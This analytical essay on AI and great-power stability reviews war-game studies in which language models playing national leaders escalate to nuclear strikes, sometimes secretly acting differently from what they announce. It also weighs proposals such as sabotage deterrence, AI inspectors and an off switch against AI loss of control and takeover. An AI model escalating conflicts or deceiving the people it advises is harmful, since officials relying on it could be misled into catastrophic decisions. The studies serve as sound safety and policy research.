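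The organizers can change how competent governments are and how much they worry about AI. In one version, the American government is much more competent and worried than the organizers expect it to be in reality, and it leads an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible. In another, China is the competent and worried power, and it finds American dominance as unacceptable as human extinction. Cooperation in the first version is mostly an assumption, though players can still find out what might break it. After a game that ended without a pause, one participant thought China had been too timid and should have pushed for a deal much earlier.

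### AI models as national leaders

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight fictional countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. That year Max Lamparth and colleagues also compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), they found that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

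Payne, of King's College London, then tested newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. One country had better technology but weaker conventional forces, and the other had a leader who was inclined to take risks. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

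If both sides of the games against copies are counted, each model made 14 appearances:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both through accidents |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear posturing. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, but no model picked one in about 650 choices. After 268 nuclear threats and strikes, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

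GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its appearances with a deadline, but in only one of six without. It lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was. In one game it was mostly restrained for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign on the 19th, just before time ran out. It described the attack as strictly limited to military targets, but an accident turned it into all-out war.

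Several games began with one country rising and the other declining, which makes them the closest to the turbulence scenario. In each, Payne found models reasoning that they should act before the balance shifted, much as the theory of preventive war predicts. But the instructions had told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. This weakens the support for the theory, because the models may have been repeating their instructions rather than reaching that conclusion themselves.

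### Why the results differ

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar escalation but didn't see it at first. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long and bitter border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the crisis ended even more calmly, without demonstrations. In the third, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis led to nuclear strikes.

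League and Dawson suggest that the objectives of a game, rather than the disposition of the models, may cause escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, attribute escalation to the text that models learn from, which in their view contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. Both explanations could be partly true, since a model might learn many ways to win a nuclear confrontation from that text but use them only when told to win.

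League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players could make any move they could describe, whereas Payne's had to choose from a list, and only Payne's were given specific goals at the start. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered. A fairly cheap experiment could separate the two by running the same models a few hundred times in every combination, with and without specific goals and with and without a list of moves.

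Payne's samples are also small. A model that started an all-out nuclear war in 10 per cent of its appearances would have a 23 per cent chance of starting none in 14, so it is not very reassuring that Claude started none. The difference between Claude's 12 uses of tactical weapons and GPT-5.2's nine is not convincing either. If the appearances were independent, two equally aggressive models would differ by at least that much over a third of the time.

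The effect of the deadline on GPT-5.2 is much harder to attribute to luck, since chance would produce a split as lopsided as one in six against eight in eight only about three times in a thousand. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, including fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the time limit from the story, but he thinks the time limit is the more likely cause because each model behaved consistently across scenarios.

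The rules favoured escalation in other ways. Accidents could only make a crisis worse. Payne also scored the games by territory and survival, so a model that gave up some land to avoid a nuclear war counted as the loser. If these had been real crises, most people would consider GPT-5.2's uneventful game against itself the best result in the tournament.

A small project from May 2026 shows how rules can push in the opposite direction. In *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L, 2026), Claude, GPT, Gemini and a DeepSeek model each played the company that built it in a race to AGI. More communication led to more cooperation, but the models always told the truth about their actions, which removed the main reason real competitors distrust each other.

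Human games have similar problems. League and Dawson note that players bring their own backgrounds and moods, and that games encourage them to act when real leaders might wait. Many games presented as analytical don't control for these effects or are run too few times to measure them. Human games are still a useful comparison for the nuclear results. Reid Pauly studied declassified American war games from the Cold War and found that officials were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in play. If players are generally too ready to act, the officials' restraint is stronger evidence of real reluctance, and the models' lack of restraint is more worrying.

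The human games and the simulations with AI players are almost useless for estimating probabilities. Their designers choose the crisis, the players know that nothing real is at stake, and small changes to the instructions can reverse the outcome. They are much more useful for finding moves and mistakes that an analyst working alone might miss. One example is the conflict between fighting China and asking for its help. A model that assumes states are rational and know who attacked them would leave this conflict out, because it depends on what officials would believe in the first few days.

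### Advice in a fast crisis

Payne says nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but defence ministries and intelligence agencies are exploring their use as advisers. With enough time, officials could ask several models the same question in different ways and see whether the answers changed. In a crisis that lasts hours, they might ask only once, and the question would probably mention the deadline.

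The rivals of a leading AI state would be asking what to do before it became too strong to resist. Under that deadline, a model that had been cautious in months of peacetime testing might recommend an attack, as GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests. Tests using scenarios with no deadline would not have revealed the problem.

The models also made bad predictions at critical moments. In one game, Claude was far ahead with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. In another, Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of making empty threats might conceal a real attack, but still predicted only a threat. The actual result was all-out nuclear war, so an official relying on Gemini's forecast would have been misled.

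Choosing the most restrained adviser might not solve the problem. In the open-ended games, other models learned that GPT-5.2 would not respond forcefully and exploited this. A government also can't choose its rival's adviser. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side used nuclear weapons in 40 turns, whereas a game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn. Each pairing played only one game, and the scenarios differed. The Claude game was a struggle between a rising and a declining power, while the GPT-5.2 game was a test of alliances. These results therefore don't establish that one pairing is safe and the other dangerous.

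## Proposals for keeping the peace while one side leads

Bostrom and colleagues want the path to superintelligence to meet a requirement they call conditional stabilization. If only drastic measures could prevent a catastrophic coordination failure, those measures should be available and somebody should carry them out in time. They might include setting up a singleton. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage could act without anyone else's consent, for example by stopping all other work on dangerous AI.

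The actor would first have to gain the advantage, and to its rivals, a state that seeks supremacy to stabilize the world looks the same as one that seeks it for conquest. Their reaction could produce the turbulence that Bostrom and colleagues want to avoid. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how this might happen if the United States launched a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Washington would gather AI chips and top researchers in a desert compound that foreign satellites could easily see. China would have to fear both an American success and an American accident, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that it would do nothing.

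Conditional stabilization doesn't strictly require a dominant state, though. A group of governments that could jointly halt AI development would satisfy it too.

### Denial, punishment and reassurance

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller distinguishes three ways of averting a preventive attack. A government can protect its AI so well that an attack would probably fail (denial), threaten to retaliate (punishment), or make peace more attractive to its rival (reassurance).

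The defender pays for denial up front, whether or not an attack comes. It also has many things to protect, and the attacker can pick the weakest point.

Threatening punishment costs less for a state that already has strong armed forces, but the threat has to be believable. A threat to wreck the attacker's AI in return may not deter a state that is losing the race, since it might gladly sacrifice its own weaker AI to destroy the leader's. The leader would have to threaten something worse, and few people would believe it would retaliate massively over a corrupted training run. An attacker that expects to stay hidden would be even harder to deter.

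Reassurance matters because a desperate state may attack even when its prospects are poor, as Japan did in 1941. Mueller thinks rewards work best if they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. He also warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals will believe a state's actions over its words.

A government can combine all three, within limits. It can't make its data centres invulnerable and also leave them vulnerable so that a rival feels safer, and building the weapons it needs for retaliation looks much like preparing for a first strike. Mueller finds some measures without these drawbacks, such as getting better at identifying who carried out a covert attack.

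### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It relies on the threat of preventive attack. Under MAIM, states don't try to gain sole control of superintelligence because they expect rivals to sabotage any such project before it succeeds.

Rivals would intervene because a successful project could let its owner dominate them, and a failed one could release an AI that threatened everybody. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to this situation without having signed anything. They describe a ladder of hostile acts, from the mildest to the most severe:

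1. Spying on AI developers' offices, devices and messages.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing model weights, degrading a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including attacks on many data centres and threats to assets unrelated to AI.

A developer could try to protect a data centre from sabotage by building it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could also attack the site during construction.

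Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect MAIM to maintain itself. They want states to reach an understanding that nobody will fortify AI projects, much as the superpowers limited their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 so that each stayed exposed to the other's retaliation. They also want states to tell each other which acts would provoke which response, build large data centres far from cities, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states. They argue that better cyberweapons would make states less tempted to attack AI projects with missiles.

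States would also need to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves customers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that examine a site's code and report only whether the site complies. This could ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that makes AI hard to verify, provided both sides were sure that neither government had tampered with the inspectors and that the inspectors were not misaligned.

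MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence, because it depends on a threat to attack first rather than to retaliate. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace held because neither side could gain from a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison isn't very encouraging, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

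### Could the threat of sabotage work?

MAIM requires governments to know how far their rivals have got, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they often won't. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much, and the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed relatively little hardware. Modern War Institute contrasts this with 1949, when filters on American and British aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet nuclear test. A superintelligence would leave no such debris, and even in 1949 some senior officials refused to believe the evidence.

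Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose that a rival has a 5 per cent chance of making such a bid in any year. Spies would notice a real bid 90 per cent of the time, but would also report one in 10 per cent of the years without one. When they raise the alarm, the chance that it is genuine is

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32 per cent

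A government that acted on every alarm would usually attack an innocent project. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, the chance that an alarm was genuine would rise to 83 per cent.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections. The first point is true, but poor visibility is more dangerous when a government has promised to act on what it believes. The second point is stronger, as the example suggests, but it means that MAIM works well only after states have agreed to the inspections it is supposed to bring about.

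A related complaint is that AI development has no obvious line to cross. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while a country can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is a line, which is crossed when a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation with no human involvement. They call this an intelligence recursion. They add that a threat can work without a precise line. The United States has hinted that it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how devastating the attack would have to be.

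But a recursion may be less obvious than an attack that blacks out a country, because AI systems could take over research one task at a time while people still sign off on the results. If Rendall and colleagues are right that the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably already visible, rivals could disagree today about whether somebody has started to cross the line. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, but they report that another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks. If he is right, the line would be crossed too late for rivals to respond usefully.

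Wildeford and Delaney doubt that anyone would believe a threat of sabotage, because the sabotage might fail and the victim might retaliate. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be easier than that, because leading models need huge data centres that are hard to bury, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. They seem right that sabotage could delay the next model, although it would leave existing models running elsewhere.

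Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a harder problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it no reason to stop. Suppose that sole control of superintelligence is worth 10 and that a failed or abandoned project is worth nothing. If trying uses no resources, a state should try even when the chance of sabotage is 99 per cent. If trying uses resources worth 2, it should give up once the chance of sabotage is above 80 per cent. If giving up also brings a reward of 1, such as a share in somebody else's AI, that threshold falls to 70 per cent.

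Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fortifying a project against sabotage is expensive and slows the racer, and that a state that does it anyway reveals its intentions. They also say that MAIM could be useful even if it did not prevent superintelligence. That is reasonable, but it makes MAIM much weaker than the nuclear deterrence it is named after. States might then carry out the sabotage instead of just threatening it, as they do in the first game Root models.

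The last major objection is escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that under its 2018 nuclear policy, the United States might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China could decide that American dominance was less risky than an attack. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues instead fear that China would act too readily, and warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that superintelligence creates the danger of escalation with or without MAIM. In their view, MAIM replaces unplanned attacks with an escalation ladder that both sides understand.

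Whether that is an improvement depends on how likely war would be without MAIM. If the chance was 20 per cent and MAIM halved it, the risk would fall by 10 percentage points, a very large gain. If Burdette and Demelash are right that the chance is low, say 2 per cent, MAIM could remove at most 2 percentage points, and it could easily add more than that, because the threat works only if governments come to see some AI projects as acts of war. Mueller gives the leading side nearly the opposite advice, to avoid overselling what AGI could do for its armed forces.

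### Resilience

A leader threatened with sabotage can make its AI harder to sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States do this by making its AI industry more resilient. They also recommend that it develop ways to counter the fast-changing military capabilities that AI might give its adversaries. They were inspired by the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes and to keep the country's long-term options open, rather than to win the race or slow it.

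A state can start on its own, so the strategy doesn't depend on Chinese cooperation or on a correct forecast of when AGI will arrive. But a race that continues at full speed still gives developers reasons to neglect safety. Sturdier data centres would also do little to stop a misaligned AI that is running inside them.

Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other closely, and keep investing so that neither fell decisively behind. Both would prepare their societies for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no one could gain total dominance at a single moment. If he is wrong and one side surges ahead, the promises would be under the most strain when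 they were most needed. He says the strategy has "shock absorbers" for such moments, but these are largely the same promises and preparations.

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to stay vulnerable, while Frelinger and Mueller want them to be resilient. Both arrangements could be stable, but moving from the first to the second could be dangerous because a rival may attack while it still can.

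Suppose the leader's AI has some chance of becoming a threat that would cost the rival 10. An attack costs the rival 2 and has a 60 per cent chance of removing the threat. As long as the leader stays vulnerable, the rival does better to wait and attack only if the threat proves real. Now suppose the leader is about to finish defences that will cut the attack's chance of success to 20 per cent. A later attack would gain the rival nothing on average, since 0.2 × 10 is no more than it costs. The rival must attack now or never, and attacking now pays if

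(chance that the threat is real) × 0.6 × 10 > 2

If a rival puts the chance at 30 per cent, it does not attack, and the defences have worked. If it puts the chance at 40 per cent, it attacks, although it would have waited if the leader had not hardened its data centres. Hardening many sites gradually is less provocative than building a single fortress because it leaves the rival no obvious last chance to attack.

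Resilience could also reassure a state that is behind. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries will have to live with frequent AI accidents, and that the long-term winner will be whoever has the largest benefit left after subtracting the damage. A country that adopts advanced AI later but manages it better could therefore win. If the leader gains 10 units of benefit a year from AI and loses 4 to accidents, a follower that starts two years later, gains the same amount and loses only 2 would catch up in total benefit eight years after the leader started. A government that believed this would have less reason to attack, provided it also believed that the leader would not use those eight years to dominate it.

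### Restraint

Resilience protects the leader, but other countries can still fear it. Patell and Guest therefore ask how the United States could show that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They call such a threat "trampling". They are trying to solve the commitment problem, and they give two reasons why AI makes it harder than usual.

One problem, called the power shift problem, is that a penalty that would restrain the United States today may no longer do so once AI has made the country vastly richer and stronger. The other, called the type shift problem, is that intentions can change. Voters may elect a different president, and a president who was sincere before gaining overwhelming power may feel differently afterwards.

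Governments often try to prove their intentions through costly signals, but Patell and Guest show that some kinds of cost cannot prove that a government with powerful AI is peaceful. Suppose that any American government would gain 20 from using powerful AI peacefully, and that an aggressive one would gain 50 by dominating its rivals. Both would gain nothing if a preventive war stopped them first. A peaceful government would therefore sacrifice up to 20 to prevent that war, and an aggressive one would sacrifice up to 50. Because the aggressive government would match any sacrifice the peaceful one was willing to make, rivals could not use the sacrifice to tell them apart. The same is true of a fixed cost that the government must pay later regardless of how it behaves.

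A loss works better if it depends on behaviour. For example, a country that breaks a public promise damages its reputation, though it might not care if it no longer needed anyone. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a deposit that the United States would forfeit if it trampled others. In the example, a deposit of more than 30 would make even the aggressive government behave. But if AI multiplied both prizes by ten, the deposit would have to exceed 300, which might be more than the country could have afforded when it made the promise.

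One suggestion is to use computing power as the deposit. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The deposit would become more valuable as AI did, which partly addresses the power shift problem. The United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to surprise the host and the victim at the same time.

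Patell and Guest also discuss foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling difficult or impossible instead of only discouraging it. The United States could build AI systems that lacked the necessary abilities or refused to help. They acknowledge that nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably, and that rivals would have to be sure there was no secret model without the restriction. They also note that a model that never touched weapons could still make scientific discoveries with military uses, and might help build a successor without the restriction. A mechanism strong enough to bind every later generation could make mistakes in the first generation permanent.

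The measures Washington could adopt soon are more modest. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, open its most secret weapons programmes to more oversight, and require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. At present a president can use limited force without asking Congress first, but must report it within 48 hours and stop 60 days later unless Congress approves. An attack with AI weapons could be over before either deadline.

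These steps would not convince a rival that was certain the leader would overpower it, but few rivals will be certain. In the earlier worked example where each side loses 4 in a war, the rival attacks only if it thinks the chance of losing its position is above 50 per cent. Suppose it sees an 80 per cent chance that AI will give the leader overwhelming power. If it is also certain that the leader would use that power, it attacks. If modest signals persuade it that the chance of the leader using that power is only 60 per cent, its estimated chance of losing its position falls to 48 per cent and it waits.

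Patell and Guest acknowledge that the signals could backfire. New rules for AI superweapons might lead foreign governments to believe that the United States expected to have such weapons. The proposal also relies on institutions such as Congress to make promises harder to break. China has fewer independent institutions, so Americans would have good reason to doubt its promises if it were the leader.

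### An off switch for AI

Agreed limits would avoid much of this by keeping any state from getting far enough ahead to need restraining. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four possible futures. In one, governments mostly leave AI companies alone, and in another, the United States races for global control. A third depends on threats of sabotage and resembles MAIM. In the fourth, which they favour, governments first build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to monitor dangerous AI work and stop it everywhere. They later use it to halt frontier development until researchers know how to continue safely, which might take decades.

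They rate the risks of each future as low, middling or high:

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Middling |
| American project for global control | High | Low | High | High |
| Little government involvement | High | High | Middling | Middling |
| Threats of sabotage | Middling | Low | High | Middling |

These ratings are subjective judgements by people who expect uncontrolled superintelligence to cause human extinction by default. The favourable ratings in the top row also apply to a halt that governments have already set up, and Barnett and Scher admit that setting one up would be difficult.

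The off switch is easier to defend than the halt. Governments that don't think AI is about to escape human control can still see the value of being able to stop it if they change their minds. The off switch also comes closest to what Bostrom and colleagues ask for in conditional stabilization, since it prepares a drastic measure in advance and doesn't require one state to dominate the rest.

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss voluntary pauses as an aspiration, because armed forces want many of the abilities that would trigger a pause and each side would suspect the other of secretly continuing. They think limits will hold only if states can impose them by force. Barnett and Scher partly agree, since they ask what could turn a standoff based on sabotage into a verified agreement. They also point out that the standoff would require AI projects to have an awkward level of security, strong enough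 to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let foreign governments spy and interfere.

Verification is the obvious weak point of these proposals. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a case where physical measurements helped. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. AI has no comparable physical signature, and attempts to read a model's intentions from its inner workings are not yet reliable enough to satisfy all experts, let alone two hostile governments.

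A halt might not need to pass that test. Inspectors who only had to establish that nobody was training a very large model could count chips and measure electricity use. This would reveal less than examining the models themselves, so it would avoid some of the secrecy problems that Vaynman and Volpe describe. But it would become less effective over time. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a training run that needed 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites, or the agreement would have to restrict research on algorithms as well.

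### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe prefer a cartel to a general treaty. Its members might keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI by putting digital watermarks in military systems, running them on special chips and separate networks, and requiring them to explain their decisions in ways that inspectors could check. Rivals could then see what military AI they faced, and governments could later negotiate limits on particular weapons.

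The cartel would require outsiders to follow its standards in return for military AI or security guarantees. Its model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports and impose stricter conditions on everyone else. India could not buy sensitive technology from the group's members until it won an exemption in 2008.

Vaynman and Volpe give three reasons for companies to join. Some buyers pay more for certified products, as they do for certified wood. Exclusion can be expensive. American chemical firms, for example, risked losing an estimated $600 million a year if they stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments can also supply help that companies can't provide themselves, as customs officers do in the scheme that keeps conflict diamonds off the market. These are good reasons to expect companies to comply with rules that governments have already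 agreed on, but they don't explain why the American and Chinese governments would agree to such rules.

A more serious difficulty is that, according to Vaynman and Volpe, the cartel can work only if the first state to reach AGI doesn't gain a massive advantage and nobody can profit much from cheating before being caught. The turbulence scenario begins when the first condition fails. The cartel might prevent a dangerous lead from appearing while the powers are nearly level, but it would probably not survive such a lead.

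Watermarks also identify a military system only if its owner wants it identified, because a state that was cheating would leave them out. Special chips and separate networks are harder to fake, but a state could still run military software on civilian machines. The rules would also cover only AI in weapons, not the training of frontier models, so the cartel would do little about an AI that became dangerous in a commercial laboratory.

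### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Diplomacy between the United States and China is far from any of these schemes. In November 2023 both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement by 28 countries and the European Union that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Their officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts.

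After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America notes in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

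Even a written promise of human control over nuclear weapons might do little to limit AI's role. Herbert Lin of Stanford University, cited by the Modern War Institute, complains that governments rarely define phrases such as "human in the loop". An AI could decide whether an attack was under way and leave a person a few minutes to approve the response without breaking the promise.

The incident channel is the more useful result. In RAND's exercise, in which AI agents attacked Los Angeles, American players needed China's help but first suspected China of the attack. A trusted line to Beijing could shorten the dangerous first week of such a crisis. Like the US-Soviet hotline of 1963, it requires no inspections and little sacrifice. But it works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States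 shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon. A government under suspicion would also have to persuade the other side that its AI had acted without orders, which would be hard because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing.

### How the proposals compare

Each proposal acts on a different part of the chain that leads from a lead in AI to a takeover.

| Proposal | Link it would break | What it assumes | How it could make matters worse |
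|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of sabotage (MAIM) | The lead, by keeping it open to challenge | Rivals can recognize a bid for dominance and stop it without a war | False alarms; attacks on AI become normal |
| Resilience (AGI Rideout, Resilient Equilibrium) | The attack | The leader can protect enough of its AI in time | Rivals strike before the defences are ready |
| Restraint | The attack, by weakening the motive | Promises outlast changes in power and leadership | Rivals conclude that superweapons are coming |
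| Off switch and halt | The race and the AI's opening | Governments agree on the danger and can find hidden computing power | A cheat gains a secret lead; the enforcers abuse their power |
| AI cartel | The loss of coordination | Nobody is far ahead | Excluded states race in secret |
| Dialogue and incident channel | The loss of coordination | Each side answers and believes the other | A government uses talks to deceive or to gain time |

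The main disagreement is about how quickly power could shift. If Mazarr is right that superintelligence will come gradually, resilience and modest restraint may be enough, and threats of sabotage would add danger for little benefit. If AI that improves itself could put one state far ahead within months, promises would be worth much less, and governments would need some way to stop a project, such as MAIM or the off switch. The off switch is safer, but governments would have to build it before the emergency, while a state can resort to sabotage at almost any time.

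The proposals also differ in timing. Two governments can open an incident channel in weeks, but protecting an AI industry or setting up inspections takes years, and the cartel has to form before anyone gains a large lead. A leader that fortified its data centres before offering inspections would look for years like a state preparing to dominate. Opening some sites to inspection first would give its rivals less reason to attack before the defences were finished.
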